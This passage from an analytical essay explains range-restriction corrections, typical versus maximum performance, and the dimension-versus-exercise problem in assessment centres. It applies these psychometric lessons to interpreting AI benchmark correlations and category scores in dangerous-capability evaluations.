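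### Correcting for a narrow range of scores

The second correction is for range restriction. If an employer hires only people with high test scores, the employees available to study all have similar scores, and the test appears to predict job performance less well than it would among all applicants.

Suppose the observed correlation among employees is 0.25, and that test scores are 1.5 times as spread out among applicants. Measure both the test and performance in units of the employees' standard deviation. Each extra unit on the test then goes with 0.25 extra units of performance. The test accounts for 0.25², or 0.0625, of the variance in performance and leaves 0.9375 unexplained. Now assume that both the slope and the unexplained variance are the same among applicants. The wider spread raises the explained part to 0.25² × 1.5², or 0.1406, and the total to 1.0781. The correlation among applicants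 is

√(0.1406 / 1.0781) = 0.36

In general, for an observed correlation *r* and a ratio of spreads *U*, the corrected value is *Ur* / √(1 + *r*²(*U*² − 1)).

*U* is hard to find because researchers need to know how scores varied among applicants, and usually only studies that tested applicants before hiring have this data. In most meta-analyses that Sackett and colleagues examined, about 80% of studies had instead tested current employees. Meta-analysts took the ratio from the few studies that reported one and applied it to all of them. For example, a European meta-analysis obtained ratios for 20 of its 120 studies, which averaged 1.61. Correcting for this ratio and for unreliability raised the estimated validity of ability tests from 0.29 to 0.62, although 78% of the studies were of current employees.

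Sackett's team argued that the range of scores in these studies is rarely restricted much, because the employer had hired people by some other method. For example, a firm might interview its applicants, hire the top half, and later give them an ability test. If interview scores and test scores correlate 0.5, hiring reduces the spread of interview scores to 60% of what it was, but reduces the spread of test scores only to 92%. The right value of *U* for the test is then 1.09, but someone who assumed that the firm had hired on the test would use 1.67. A correlation of 0.5 is also high, since the team found none higher between two different kinds of hiring method.

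The best-known estimate of how well general mental ability predicts job performance came from the US Employment Service's General Aptitude Test Battery. Correcting for unreliability raised the observed correlation from 0.28 to 0.36, and John Hunter's correction for range restriction raised it to 0.51. Hunter used a ratio of 1.5 between the spread of scores among applicants for a job and the spread among workers in that job, with workers in all the jobs studied standing in for the applicants. Sackett's team thought such a large ratio was impossible unless nearly every employer had already used a very similar test. In 264 later studies with the same battery, the ratio was 1.06. Sackett's team dropped the correction where they had no trustworthy ratio, which lowered the estimate to 0.31.

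The lower estimate for work samples comes from newer and cleaner data, and this argument does not explain it. Roth and colleagues made no correction for range restriction. Of the 54 studies they pooled, 53 had tested current employees, so there is almost no direct evidence on how well work samples given to applicants predict their later performance.

### The critics' replies

Ones and Viswesvaran (2023), in *A response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*, object that Sackett's team assumed there was little range restriction when it could have checked. The test battery's manual reports the spread of scores in every sample, and Hunter had used those figures. Employers often re-examine a test they already use for hiring, so scores in studies of current employees can be as restricted as in any other study. Low scorers may also leave or lose their jobs, and high scorers may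 be promoted, which narrows the range however they were hired.

Ones and Viswesvaran prefer estimates that depend on the complexity of the job. With Hunter's simpler correction, the validity of general mental ability is 0.58 for professional and managerial jobs and 0.25 for unskilled ones. With a later method for indirect range restriction, the figures are 0.74 and 0.39. Sackett's team had adopted the principle that underestimating validity is better than overestimating it. Ones and Viswesvaran reject this principle because a deliberately conservative estimate is biased.

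Part of the disagreement is about which group to compare the employees with. Applicants for a particular job vary less than the whole workforce, by about 10% on average in one large comparison. Ones and Viswesvaran would accept an adjustment of this size. Reducing Hunter's ratio by 10% gives 1.35 and lowers the estimate for the test battery to about 0.46, much closer to the old figure than to the new one. On the other side, *A longitudinal meta-analysis of range restriction estimates and general mental ability* (Steel and Fariborzi, 2024) identifies the use of national norms instead of recent local applicants as a source of overestimates.

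*Correcting for range restriction in meta-analysis* (Sackett, Berry and colleagues, 2023) replies to other critics and supports the correction whenever researchers have the information to make it. *Hocus-pocus and hydraulics functions* (Schoen) goes further than either side and calls it dubious to use corrected validities for hiring at all. The dispute continued in 2025, when *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues) affirmed the case for using ability tests.

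Sackett's team has the better argument about whether a ratio from one kind of study can be applied to another. Its assumption that the remaining range restriction is small is less secure for the test battery, where there are figures to check. So the hiring evidence doesn't settle whether work samples predict performance better than signs such as general ability. If the critics are right, general ability predicts performance in complex jobs better than work samples do on any estimate, though nobody has made a comparable correction for work samples.

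### Typical and maximum performance

Validity also depends on whether job performance is measured as what people usually do or the best they can do. In 1988, Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli compared the two in supermarket cashiers. They measured typical performance as cashiers' speed over ordinary weeks, and maximum performance as the same cashiers' speed during a short test they knew was timed. The two were only weakly related. Cashiers' speed in one ordinary week correlated 0.80 on average with their speed in another, so unsteady work was not the main reason for the weak relationship.

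Effort explains much of the gap. Almost everyone tries hard for a few minutes under observation, so differences in maximum performance mostly reflect knowledge and skill. Over months, differences in effort matter too. The US Army's hands-on tests, which soldiers took under observation, measured something close to maximum performance. *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring* cites Army results in which general mental ability correlated 0.65 with soldiering proficiency but only 0.15 with a factor based on ratings by supervisors and peers. Both figures are corrected for range restriction. The ratings partly reflect the raters' habits, so effort may not account for the whole difference, but how well the same test appears to predict performance depends heavily on how performance is measured.

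Dangerous-capability evaluations usually try to measure a model's maximum performance, since developers want to know the most it could do for an attacker. A language model's results vary with the instructions, the tools and the number of attempts. For example, a model that succeeds at a task in 5% of attempts has poor typical performance, but if attempts are independent, it has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50.

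Which figure matters depends on the harm. Someone attacking a network can often run a program 50 times easily and can see at once whether it worked, so the higher figure better reflects the risk. In a laboratory, each attempt may take weeks and use scarce materials, and a novice may not recognise which result is the right one, so the 5% is more informative. A single rule for all categories, such as counting the best of 50 attempts, would make biology and cyber scores look comparable when they aren't.

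### From job applicants to AI models

The correlation between applicants' test scores and their job performance shows how well the test ranks them, which is usually what an employer needs. It gives no information about their absolute level of performance. If every applicant became twice as productive overnight, the correlation would stay the same. An AI developer has to decide whether a model has passed a fixed threshold, and even a correlation of 0.95 wouldn't show which test score corresponds to that threshold. To find that score, evaluators need to match particular scores to particular outcomes.

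There are also far fewer models than job applicants. With ten models and an observed correlation of 0.33, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.38 to 0.79. The true uncertainty is greater, because that calculation treats the models as independent. Many are successive versions from one company and share much of their training data, so ten models may provide little more information than three or four independent ones.

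The choice of models can also make a test look better or worse than it is. Nearly all scores rise from one generation of models to the next, so comparing weak old models with strong new ones produces high correlations, much as leaving out the middle third of workers did. Range restriction, which occurs when the models compared have similar scores, lowers correlations. If a benchmark correlates 0.9 with some outcome across all models, and the newest models have only a third of the full spread in scores, the correlation among the newest is about 0.57. The lower figure is the relevant one for a developer choosing between two current models.

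The formula for range restriction can't safely extend a result to models more capable than any yet tested, because it assumes that the slope and scatter stay the same outside the observed range. In hiring, the unobserved people are mostly rejected applicants with lower scores, and many people with low scores hold jobs elsewhere. The missing cases in AI are future models with higher scores, and the developer wants to know whether the old relationship will hold for them.

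Research on AI risk could easily repeat two mistakes from hiring research. If experts have seen a model's benchmark scores before they judge how dangerous it is, their judgements will agree with the scores for that reason alone, as happened in the studies with an average correlation of 0.69. A test may also agree with a criterion merely because the two are alike. Smith cites a 1982 review by Robertson and Kandola, in which tests of decision-making had a median correlation of 0.75 with performance in longer exercises of a similar kind. Robertson and Kandola warned that such figures can be read as measures of reliability, since they compare one test with another. Checking a short hacking benchmark against a longer one has the same weakness.

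In most threat models, a person uses an AI model to carry out the attack, so a test of the model alone samples only part of the job. Suppose attackers' skill and resources account for 80% of the variation in how far they get, and the choice of model accounts for 20%. Then even a perfect measure of model quality would have a correlation of only 0.45 (√0.20) with the results of individual attacks. If researchers averaged the results of many similar attackers for each model, the correlation could be close to 1. A low correlation across individual attackers therefore doesn't show that a test is useless for comparing models.

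A small average effect can also matter a lot when success is rare. If attackers' overall ability follows a bell curve and only those more than four standard deviations above the average succeed, about 3 in 100,000 do. A model that improves everyone by half a standard deviation raises this to about 23 in 100,000. The exact numbers depend on the shape of the curve at its far end, and hiring studies are little help there because they mostly cover ordinary workers.

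## Why the categories of assessment centres failed

An assessment centre is a hiring or promotion procedure in which candidates do several realistic exercises, such as a role play, a group discussion and a presentation. Trained raters watch and, after each exercise, score the candidate on qualities such as planning, persuasion and judgement, which psychologists call dimensions and employers usually call competencies. The employer then averages a candidate's planning ratings across the exercises to get a planning score. A dimension is therefore a category in the same sense as "biology" or "cyberattack" in AI testing.

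*Assessment centers do not measure competencies* (Dewberry, 2024) traces assessment centres to the selection of German officers in the late 1920s. During the Second World War the American Office of Strategic Services, the forerunner of the CIA, adapted the method to choose spies and saboteurs, adding the grid of traits and exercises that most centres still use. By the early 1970s hundreds of North American organisations were running assessment centres. Doubts about the traits began in the 1950s, when an analysis of the wartime spy ratings found that the ratings grouped by exercise rather than by trait.

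### Separating the label from the task

In 1959 the psychologists Campbell and Fiske proposed a check on whether tests measure the traits they are named after. The tester measures at least two traits by at least two methods and correlates all the scores in a table called a multitrait-multimethod matrix. In an assessment centre, the traits are the dimensions and the methods are the exercises. The invented example below has two of each. In its in-tray exercise, candidates work through a manager's letters and memos.

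| | Planning, in-tray | Persuasion, in-tray | Planning, discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Persuasion, in-tray** | 0.60 | | |
| **Planning, discussion** | 0.25 | 0.20 | |
| **Persuasion, discussion** | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.60 |

If planning is a stable ability, the two planning ratings should correlate strongly, which Campbell and Fiske called convergent validity. They should also correlate more strongly with each other than with persuasion ratings from the same exercise, which is part of discriminant validity. The ratings in this table meet neither condition. Planning ratings from the in-tray exercise have a correlation of 0.25 with planning ratings from the discussion, but 0.60 with persuasion ratings from the in-tray exercise.

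Factor analysis can explain such a table by a few underlying factors. Each rating has a loading on each factor, which is its correlation with that factor if the factors are uncorrelated. Two ratings that load on the same factor correlate by the product of their loadings. This example is simple enough to work out by hand:

1. Even ratings that share neither a dimension nor an exercise correlate 0.20. A general factor on which all four ratings load 0.45 accounts for this, because 0.45 × 0.45 is about 0.20.
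2. Subtracting 0.20 from every correlation leaves 0.40 between ratings from the same exercise, 0.05 between ratings of the same dimension, and zero elsewhere.
3. A factor for each exercise, with loadings of 0.63, accounts for the 0.40.
4. A factor for each dimension, with loadings of only 0.22, accounts for the 0.05.

Squaring a loading gives the share of a single rating's variance that the factor explains, which is 20% for the general factor, 40% for the exercise factor and 5% for the dimension factor. The other 35% is error or specific to that rating. With larger tables, a computer searches for the loadings that best reproduce the correlations, and the analyst names each factor after the ratings that load on it.

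More than one set of factors can fit the same correlations. Here, two exercise factors that correlate 0.33 with each other would account for the correlations without a general factor. Part of the dispute over assessment centres has been about which description to use.

### The dispute over dimensions

Sackett and Dreher (1982) applied these methods to assessment centres in three organisations. In the first, ratings of the same dimension in different exercises correlated 0.07 on average, while ratings of different dimensions in the same exercise correlated 0.64. The figures were 0.11 and 0.40 in the second organisation, and 0.51 and 0.65 in the third. The factors matched the exercises, not the dimensions. Critics replied that the analysis was inappropriate and the centres unusual, but *A further examination of the constructs underlying assessment center ratings* found exercise factors again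 in two new data sets and in three studies by other researchers.

The categories probably failed because candidates perform differently from one exercise to the next, rather than because raters who like a candidate's performance mark up every dimension. Lievens, in *Trying to Understand the Different Pieces of the Construct Validity Puzzle*, tested the raters by asking 26 psychologists, 20 managers and 27 students to rate performances with known patterns. The ratings showed distinct dimensions only when a candidate behaved consistently across exercises and was better on some dimensions than on others, and even then not with every type of rater. So at least some raters can tell dimensions apart when the performance shows clear differences between them. Raters in real centres also largely agree with one another. Putka and Hoffman (2013), in *Clarifying the Contribution of Assessee-, Dimension-,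 Exercise-, and Assessor-Related Effects*, put the reliability of one rater's score for one dimension in one exercise at 0.76.

The scoring procedure has some effect. According to a course summary, *Personnel Selection, Placement, and Classification*, ratings of the same dimension correlated 0.29 on average when raters scored each exercise separately, and 0.43 when they scored each dimension across all the exercises. The second procedure may be more accurate, or it may just encourage raters to be consistent.

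In 2001 Lievens and Conway pooled 34 sets of ratings and reached a more favourable conclusion, that dimensions and exercises each accounted for 34% of the variance. Both then joined a reanalysis, *Revised estimates of dimension and exercise variance components* (Lance, Lambert and colleagues, 2004), which put exercises at 52% and dimensions at 14%. The earlier statistical model had assumed that exercise factors were uncorrelated. People who did well in one exercise tended to do well in others, and under that assumption this raised the estimate for dimensions. The remaining 14% came from a single factor common to all the dimensions, so it was not evidence that planning, for example, differs from persuasion. A model with several separate dimensions and correlated exercises gave usable results for only two of 39 data sets. Lance and colleagues acknowledged that they could not know which model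 was true.

Lance (2008), in *Why Assessment Centers Do Not Work the Way They Are Supposed To*, proposed that employers stop scoring candidates on dimensions and instead score how well they handle each situation. Almost all of the ten replies the journal published disagreed. Some blamed the failure on badly chosen dimensions, poorly run centres or the use of a single rating for a broad quality.

Kuncel and Sackett (2014), in *Resolving the Assessment Center Construct Validity Problem (as We Know It)*, objected that researchers had been analysing the wrong scores, because employers use averages across exercises rather than single ratings. In the invented example, averaging the planning ratings over four exercises leaves the general part at 0.20 and the dimension part at 0.05, since both are the same in every exercise. The exercise part falls from 0.40 to 0.10, because a candidate's good and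 bad exercises partly cancel out. Kuncel and Sackett count everything that carries over between exercises as dimension variance, which makes dimension variance 0.25, compared with 0.10 for exercises. They concluded from this that the problem "never existed as historically framed".

But four-fifths of that 0.25 is general performance, which is also part of the persuasion score. Kuncel and Sackett also found that a general factor was the largest part of dimension variance, and warned that this may make the scores less useful for advising candidates. Their argument supports an employer using the scores to rank candidates, but not to find out what each one is good at.

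### Studies that separated the sources

Generalizability theory is a statistical method that divides the variance in ratings among many sources, including candidates, exercises, dimensions, raters and their combinations. Putka and Hoffman applied it to 633 candidates for promotion in a US government organisation. *Everything that you have ever been told about assessment center ratings* (Jackson, Michaelides and colleagues, 2016) studied 698 candidates for senior management in South-East Asia. *Reliability in assessment centres depends on general and exercise performance* (Jackson, Michaelides and colleagues, 2022) studied 2,917 British police officers. Dewberry's review adds a smaller study by Jackson, Stillman and Atkins (2005) of retail applicants in New Zealand. The table gives percentages of the variance in dimension scores after averaging across exercises.

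| Study | General performance | Exercise | Dimension | Dimension within one exercise | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jackson, Stillman and Atkins | 32 | 34 | 2 | not estimated | 32 |
| Putka and Hoffman | 34 | 23 | 2 | 15 | 26 |
| Jackson and colleagues (2016) | 53 | 25 | 1 | 9 | 11 |
| Jackson and colleagues (2022) | 36 | 36 | 1 | 2 | 25 |

Dimensions account for only 1% or 2% of the variance in every study, even after the averaging that Kuncel and Sackett recommended. The objections from 2008 do not explain this. Putka and Hoffman's raters had 32 hours of training and used scales with several descriptions of behaviour for each rating, and the dimensions they rated were close to the six that some critics had recommended.

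A planning score is supposed to indicate how well someone plans in general. In the police study, the ratings had an average reliability of 0.38 when only performance that carried over between exercises counted as signal, and 0.91 when differences between exercises counted too. The ratings were therefore precise, but they mostly measured something other than dimensions such as planning.

Dewberry, who co-authored two of these four studies, thinks they put the matter beyond reasonable doubt. A later meta-analysis, *What Do Assessment Center Ratings Reflect?*, partly supports him. Across 19 samples and 4,963 people, general performance and exercises were again the largest sources of variance. But their shares varied considerably between centres, and the meta-analysis also emphasised dimensions that show up within particular exercises. A candidate might be persuasive in a group discussion but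 not in a written report.

Dewberry suspects that this last effect appears because many centres rate each dimension in only some of the exercises, so a good performance in one exercise raises some dimension scores and not others. This seems doubtful because Putka and Hoffman found a larger effect, 23%, in single ratings, where a good performance should raise every dimension rated in that exercise. The police centres also rated some dimensions in only some exercises, yet the effect there was 2%.

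Broader categories may do better. Hoffman, Melchers and colleagues (2011) merged narrow dimensions into a few broad ones in *Exercises and Dimensions are the Currency of Assessment Centers*. Across four samples, the broad dimensions accounted for an average of 13% of the variance in ratings, compared with 14% for general performance and 41% for exercises. The 13% may be too high, because their method could not distinguish a stable dimension from one that appears in a single exercise.

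### Prediction despite wrong labels

Overall ratings from assessment centres still predict job performance, with a corrected validity of 0.28 in a meta-analysis by Hermelin, Lievens and Robertson. Putka and Hoffman's figures suggest why. About 51% of the variance in overall scores came from general performance, 35% from exercises and 0.4% from dimensions. Employers benefit from seeing who performs well generally and who does well in exercises that resemble the job, and neither depends on the names of the dimensions. However, Fleenor found in *Constructs and developmental assessment centers* that ratings of 102 public-sector managers clustered by exercise and did not have the expected relationship with job performance.

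Defenders of dimensions have argued that because dimension ratings predict job performance, they measure what they are meant to measure. *Further Evidence for the Validity of Assessment Center Dimensions* (Meriac, Hoffman and colleagues, 2008) examined how much these ratings add to the prediction of job performance. Dewberry rightly replies to such arguments that prediction does not establish what a dimension score measures, because the score also contains general and exercise performance, and either could account for the prediction.

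Wrong labels do the most harm when someone acts on the difference between two scores. Suppose a manager scores higher on planning than on persuasion, so her employer sends her on a persuasion course. If the same raters scored both dimensions in the same exercises, her general performance and how well she did in each exercise affected both scores equally, so they cancel out of the difference. Putka and Hoffman's figures then imply that stable dimensions account for only about 5% of the variation in such differences. A little over half is error and most of the rest is specific to one exercise, so the choice of course would be close to random.

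An AI developer takes the same risk when it uses category scores to decide where to add safeguards. Suppose a new model's biology score rises sharply while its cyberattack score barely moves, and the developer strengthens only its biology safeguards. If the biology score rose because the model reasons better in general, the model may also have become more useful to hackers, and the setup of the cyberattack tests may have hidden this. The biology category is still useful for designing a biology filter, but it is a much weaker reason to leave the other safeguards unchanged.

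### General and specific abilities in people

The general factor in assessment centres resembles one that Charles Spearman proposed for mental tests in 1904. He reported that schoolboys' performance in different subjects correlated positively, for example 0.83 between classics and French and 0.51 between mathematics and music. He proposed that performance in each subject depends on one general ability plus something specific to that subject.

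This theory can be tested. If only general ability connects the subjects, the correlation between any two is the product of their loadings. Any four subjects can be split into two pairs in three ways, and multiplying the two correlations should give the same result each time. Classics with English (0.78) times mathematics with music (0.51) gives 0.40. Classics with music (0.63) times English with mathematics (0.64) also gives 0.40. Classics with mathematics (0.70) times English with music (0.51) gives 0.36, which is fairly close.

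Later researchers, with more tests and more people, found clusters that one factor could not explain. In 1993 John Carroll published a reanalysis of more than 460 data sets and arranged human abilities in three levels, with general ability at the top, about eight broad abilities such as memory and processing speed in the middle, and dozens of narrow ones at the bottom. People therefore have specific abilities that tests can measure.

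Scores for specific abilities can add little to predictions based on general ability. In 1991 Malcolm Ree and James Earles studied about 78,000 US Air Force recruits training for 82 jobs. They split the recruits' scores on the military aptitude battery into a general component and several specific components that were uncorrelated with it. Adding the specific components to the general one raised the correlation with training grades by only about 0.02 on average. In 1994, with Mark Teachout, they found a similarly small gain in predicting results on hands-on tests of job performance.

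Later critics objected to how this analysis assigns credit. It enters general ability first and credits it with all the predictive power it shares with the specific abilities, so they can only add what is left. In 2010 Jonas Lang and colleagues used a method that divides the shared part among the predictors, and found that general ability was not always the most important one. This changes the explanation more than the forecast, because adding specific scores to a general one still improves prediction only slightly, however researchers divide the credit.

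A stronger reply is that Ree and Earles studied how well people would do in a job already assigned to them, while specific abilities can help to predict the field in which people succeed. In 2007 Park, Lubinski and Benbow reported on 2,409 people who had scored in the top 1% on tests taken by the age of 13. Twenty-five years after the tests, those who had been relatively stronger in mathematics were more likely to hold patents or work in science, and those stronger in verbal ability were more likely to have written books. An AI developer choosing between biology and cyber safeguards also needs to predict a field, so the military results do not show that separate scores would be useless for that choice.

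### Test format as an AI exercise

In AI testing, the closest equivalent of an exercise is the test format: multiple-choice questions, written answers, or tasks in which the model operates software through tools. If an evaluator tests biology only with multiple-choice questions and cyberattack only through a command line, and the scores fall into two groups, nobody can tell whether the groups reflect two capabilities or two formats. Adding more tests of the same kinds would make both groups look more coherent but would not resolve this.

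Campbell and Fiske's remedy is to test each ability in each format. An evaluator could test planning an experiment and diagnosing a failed one, each with written questions and with tool-based tasks, and correlate the scores across many models. If diagnosis scores correlate more closely across formats than they do with planning scores in the same format, the label "diagnosis" is justified. Automatic scoring removes the rater's general impression as a possible cause of correlated scores. Repeated attempts reduce measurement error, whereas candidates at assessment centres usually do each exercise only once.

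Tool setup could nevertheless affect models more than exercises affect people. If a model misreads the output of one program, it may fail every task that uses that program, even if it knows the subject well. When the evaluator or the developer fixes the fault, the scores on all those tasks rise together, and the model appears to have suddenly gained a capability.

An evaluator who finds such a cluster still has to work out whether the obstacle would exist outside the test. Lance argued that differences between exercises are real differences in performance, and differences between test formats can be real too. If a real attack requires the model to operate a similar program, the failure is informative, and the tool-based score may predict risk better than the average of all the cyber tests. But if the fault lies in the evaluator's own software, an attacker with better software would not face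 it, and the low score would make the model look safer than it is.

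## How AI benchmark scores correlate and where the pattern breaks

A language model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others, and this tendency is stronger than in people. People's scores on different mental tests correlate at about 0.45 to 0.50 on average. Ilić and Gignac (2024) found an average of 0.73 among models in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. If biology and cyberattack scores rise together, both may be measuring a model's general capability. The two categories would then give a developer little more information than one.

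### From three factors to one

Early evidence suggested that several abilities underlie benchmark scores. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed the scores of 29 models, released between 2020 and the start of 2023, on 27 tasks from HELM, a public collection. The tasks correlated 0.56 on average, and three factors explained 82% of the variance. The largest was comprehension, followed by language modelling (predicting the next word of a text) and then reasoning. The correlations between factors ranged from 0.22 to 0.51.

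A test of social bias and a test of resistance to common misconceptions both loaded on the reasoning factor, which their names would not suggest. Models trained to follow instructions tended to reason better (a correlation of 0.44) and predict text worse (−0.50), so a change in training can apparently raise one ability while lowering another. But the analysis covered only 29 models for 27 tasks, and the three-factor model fitted the data poorly. Burnell's team also got its most distinct factor from next-word prediction, which developers rarely use to compare current models.

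Ilić and Gignac analyzed far more AI models, keeping 591 of the 3,862 entries on a public leaderboard after removing near-duplicates. They expected to find a general ability with reasoning, knowledge, reading and mathematics as separate abilities under it. That statistical model failed, but a simpler one fitted acceptably. It had a general factor that accounted for about 66% of the variance and one smaller factor shared by knowledge and reading.

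The three knowledge scores correlated 0.98 or 0.99 with one another. One combined medical genetics with clinical knowledge and two other health subjects, and another combined computer security with marketing and general facts. Biological knowledge would have been almost impossible to separate from security knowledge, at least with multiple-choice questions and the models of that time.

Ilić and Gignac suggest that the correlations are higher in models than in people partly because the tests were long and contained little measurement error. When they looked only at tests with 52 questions or fewer, the average correlation fell from 0.73 to 0.63. Their tests were also less varied than those psychologists give to people; for example, they included no spatial tasks. Many of the 591 models were probably modified versions of the same few originals, so the sample is less informative than 591 independent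 models would be.

A newer study, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026), analysed 156 models on ten harder and more varied benchmarks, including graduate-level science, competition mathematics, programming, and command-line tasks. A single factor explained 75% of the variance, and every benchmark loaded on it strongly, from 0.77 to 0.94. The science test had a loading of 0.94 and one of the programming tests 0.93, so general ability alone would make those two correlate at about 0.87. An evaluator who saw that correlation without the factor analysis might conclude that science and programming formed a natural category.

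The percentages from these studies aren't directly comparable, because they depend partly on the number of tests. If *k* tests all correlate *r* with one another, the largest component accounts for *r* + (1 − *r*)/*k* of their total variance. With a correlation of 0.5, that is 63% for four tests and 52% for 27. Even four unrelated tests would give 25%. The choice of method also matters, since three correlated factors and one general factor can describe much the same data, as in the dispute over assessment centres. The change from three factors to one may therefore reflect differences in tests and methods as much as differences in the models.

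### What a category label adds

Epoch AI tested category labels more directly. It sorted 15 benchmarks by hand into mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other", and calculated rank correlations, which compare the order in which two tests place the models. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different ones. (One paragraph of Epoch's online analysis gives these two figures in the opposite order, but its summary and its newsletter item, Epoch AI's *benchmark scores are well correlated*, both give 0.79 within categories.)

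The difference is small but could still be useful. If the two medians hold for every pair of tests, and tests in different categories share only general ability, then general ability accounts for 68% of the variance in a score and the category for 11% (0.79 minus 0.68). The remaining 21% is error or specific to one benchmark. In assessment centres, dimensions such as planning accounted for only 1% or 2% of the variance.

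Averaging helps more with AI benchmarks than with assessment centres. If an evaluator averages four benchmarks in each category, the benchmark-specific part of the variation falls from 21% to about 5%, while the category part stays at 11%. Subtracting a model's coding average from its mathematics average then cancels out general ability. About two-thirds of the variation in the difference would reflect the categories, compared with about 5% for stable dimensions in assessment centres. On this evidence, if a model looks better at mathematics than at coding, the difference is probably real.

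That estimate is optimistic. Some pairs of benchmarks had only five models in common, so the gap between 0.79 and 0.68 is uncertain. Some of the 11% may also come from test format, which benchmarks in one category tend to share. Coding tests usually run the program that the model writes, for example, while mathematics tests usually check a final answer. Epoch also had no biology or cyberattack category, and the results for mathematics and coding may not apply to those areas.

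### Removing general ability

Removing general ability can shrink an impressive correlation. Suppose two biology benchmarks correlate 0.80 with each other, and each correlates 0.85 with a general score. General ability alone would make them correlate 0.85 × 0.85, or 0.7225, so their partial correlation is:

(0.80 − 0.7225) / (1 − 0.7225) = 0.28

The two biology tests share something beyond general ability, but much less than their correlation of 0.80 suggests. One test accounts for 64% of the variation in the other (0.80²), but only 8% of the variation that remains once general ability is removed (0.28²).

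The result is sensitive to small errors. A general score based on a few benchmarks measures general ability imperfectly, so the tests' true correlation with that ability may be higher than 0.85. If it is 0.88, the partial correlation falls to 0.11, and at 0.90 it is slightly negative. Including the two biology tests in the general score also lowers the partial correlation, because controlling for that score then removes part of what makes them distinctive.

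Distinguishing a partial correlation of 0.28 from zero with 95% confidence requires scores from about 50 independent models. A developer that has tested ten related models can't show whether its biology category exists.

### Samples that span years of progress

Mixing old and new models in one sample can inflate correlations. Suppose two skills are uncorrelated among models released at the same time, but release date accounts for 60% of the variation in each. Their scores will correlate 0.60 across the whole sample (√0.60 × √0.60), only because both skills improved over the same years. Differences in model size can inflate correlations too, which is why *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) corrects for size.

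Epoch AI gives an example from its own data. Its scores for METR's time-horizon tests cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would rank those two the same way. Another of its benchmarks, on understanding long stories, covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings could more easily differ from those of other tests.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) estimated how much progress over time contributes to the correlation between benchmarks. Across 19 models with scores on the same five benchmarks, the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variance, accounted for 90% of the variance. Release date explained between 47% and 72% of the variation in scores, depending on the benchmark. After Krakauer subtracted a straight-line time trend from every score, the first component still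 accounted for 77% of the remaining variance. Progress over time therefore makes the general factor look larger than it is, but does not fully account for it.

A developer comparing its new model with one from three years ago can expect most benchmarks to agree, and the uncorrected correlations describe that case well. The corrected correlations are better for comparing two models released in the same month. They are also safer for judging whether a test predicts harm, because a shared trend can make a useless test look valid. For example, if AI-assisted attacks and poetry benchmark scores both rise every year, they will correlate even if skill at poetry has nothing to do with attacks.

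### One deep ability or many trained together

High correlations do not explain why models improve at many things at once. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* proposes two explanations, which it calls deep and contingent.

If the deep explanation is right, a single underlying ability determines performance on tasks that look unrelated. Developers can improve a model only by raising that ability, which makes the model better at everything. If the contingent explanation is right, models have many abilities that each take separate work to improve, and scores rise together because customers want models that can do many things and developers can afford to train them all. Benchmark scores would look almost the same in either case.

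Epoch analyzed the data behind its Capabilities Index, which combines 39 benchmarks into one score. The first principal component explained about half the variance, with positive and fairly similar weights on the benchmarks. The second component was only slightly larger than random data would produce. Models scored high on it if they did well at office tasks and operating a computer, and low if they did well at interpreting images and videos or at very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

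Epoch takes this as weak evidence for the contingent explanation. Anthropic had concentrated on models that carry out long coding tasks, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics without similar investment in it. An evaluator could easily mislabel a factor like this. From the benchmarks alone, the second component might have been named "agentic ability", but it seems to largely reflect one company's priorities. If another company had combined strong computer use with strong mathematics, the component might not have appeared.

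The two explanations have different implications for a developer that trains heavily on one domain. Suppose a company spends a year training its model almost entirely on software. If a single underlying ability drives the scores, the model's biology scores will rise too, and the company can't assume they are unchanged just because it added no biology data. A good measure of general ability would reveal increases in every category at once, and separate capability tests would add little.

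If the abilities are separate, a general score can overstate or understate a model's ability in a particular field. If a model were trained on software for a year, an index made up mostly of coding tests would overstate its ability in biology. Understating an ability is more dangerous. A company might train a model on records of failed laboratory experiments, to make it a better research assistant, and see no change in its mathematics and coding scores. A relative assessment based on general benchmarks would then show no improvement over the old model, even though the new one could give more help to someone in a laboratory. The Frontier Model Forum's advice to use tests that track broad ability is safe only while developers train models in all fields at roughly the same rate.

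DeepMind's AlphaGo surpassed every human player at Go but could do nothing else. Language models trained only to predict text from the web, however, overtook specialised systems on many language tasks. More recently, developers have paid for training material tailored to particular industries, which suggests that they don't expect general training to be enough. But Epoch points out that training on this material could also generalise well.

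Epoch suggests finding a benchmark that measures something unusual and checking whether its scores correlate with general capability. Outsiders can't easily do this, because only the developers know what their models saw in training. Haznitrama and colleagues tried something close to this on a small scale. They adapted three psychological tests designed for people, which cover abstract patterns, keeping track of hidden objects, and noticing when a rule has changed. Across ten models, the average score on these tests had a correlation of 0.86 with an average of standard benchmarks, which supports the idea of a deep underlying ability. But the picture version of the pattern test had a correlation of only 0.09 with the same benchmark average. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval for the second figure is about −0.57 to 0.68, so it is weak evidence.

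A developer could run a cleaner experiment by training copies of one model on different domains and testing each copy on all of them. Training in one domain may well help in some domains more than others. For example, training on software might help a little in biology and a lot in mathematics. If so, an evaluator would need to know which domains affect one another, and correlations among the scores of finished models are poor evidence of that.

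### Whether the general factor is weakening

Krakauer argues that the general factor peaked in 2023 and early 2024 and has since declined. The main evidence comes from dividing models by release date and repeating the analysis for each period with the same four tests, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and programming.

| Release period | Models | Average correlation | Share of first component |
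|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

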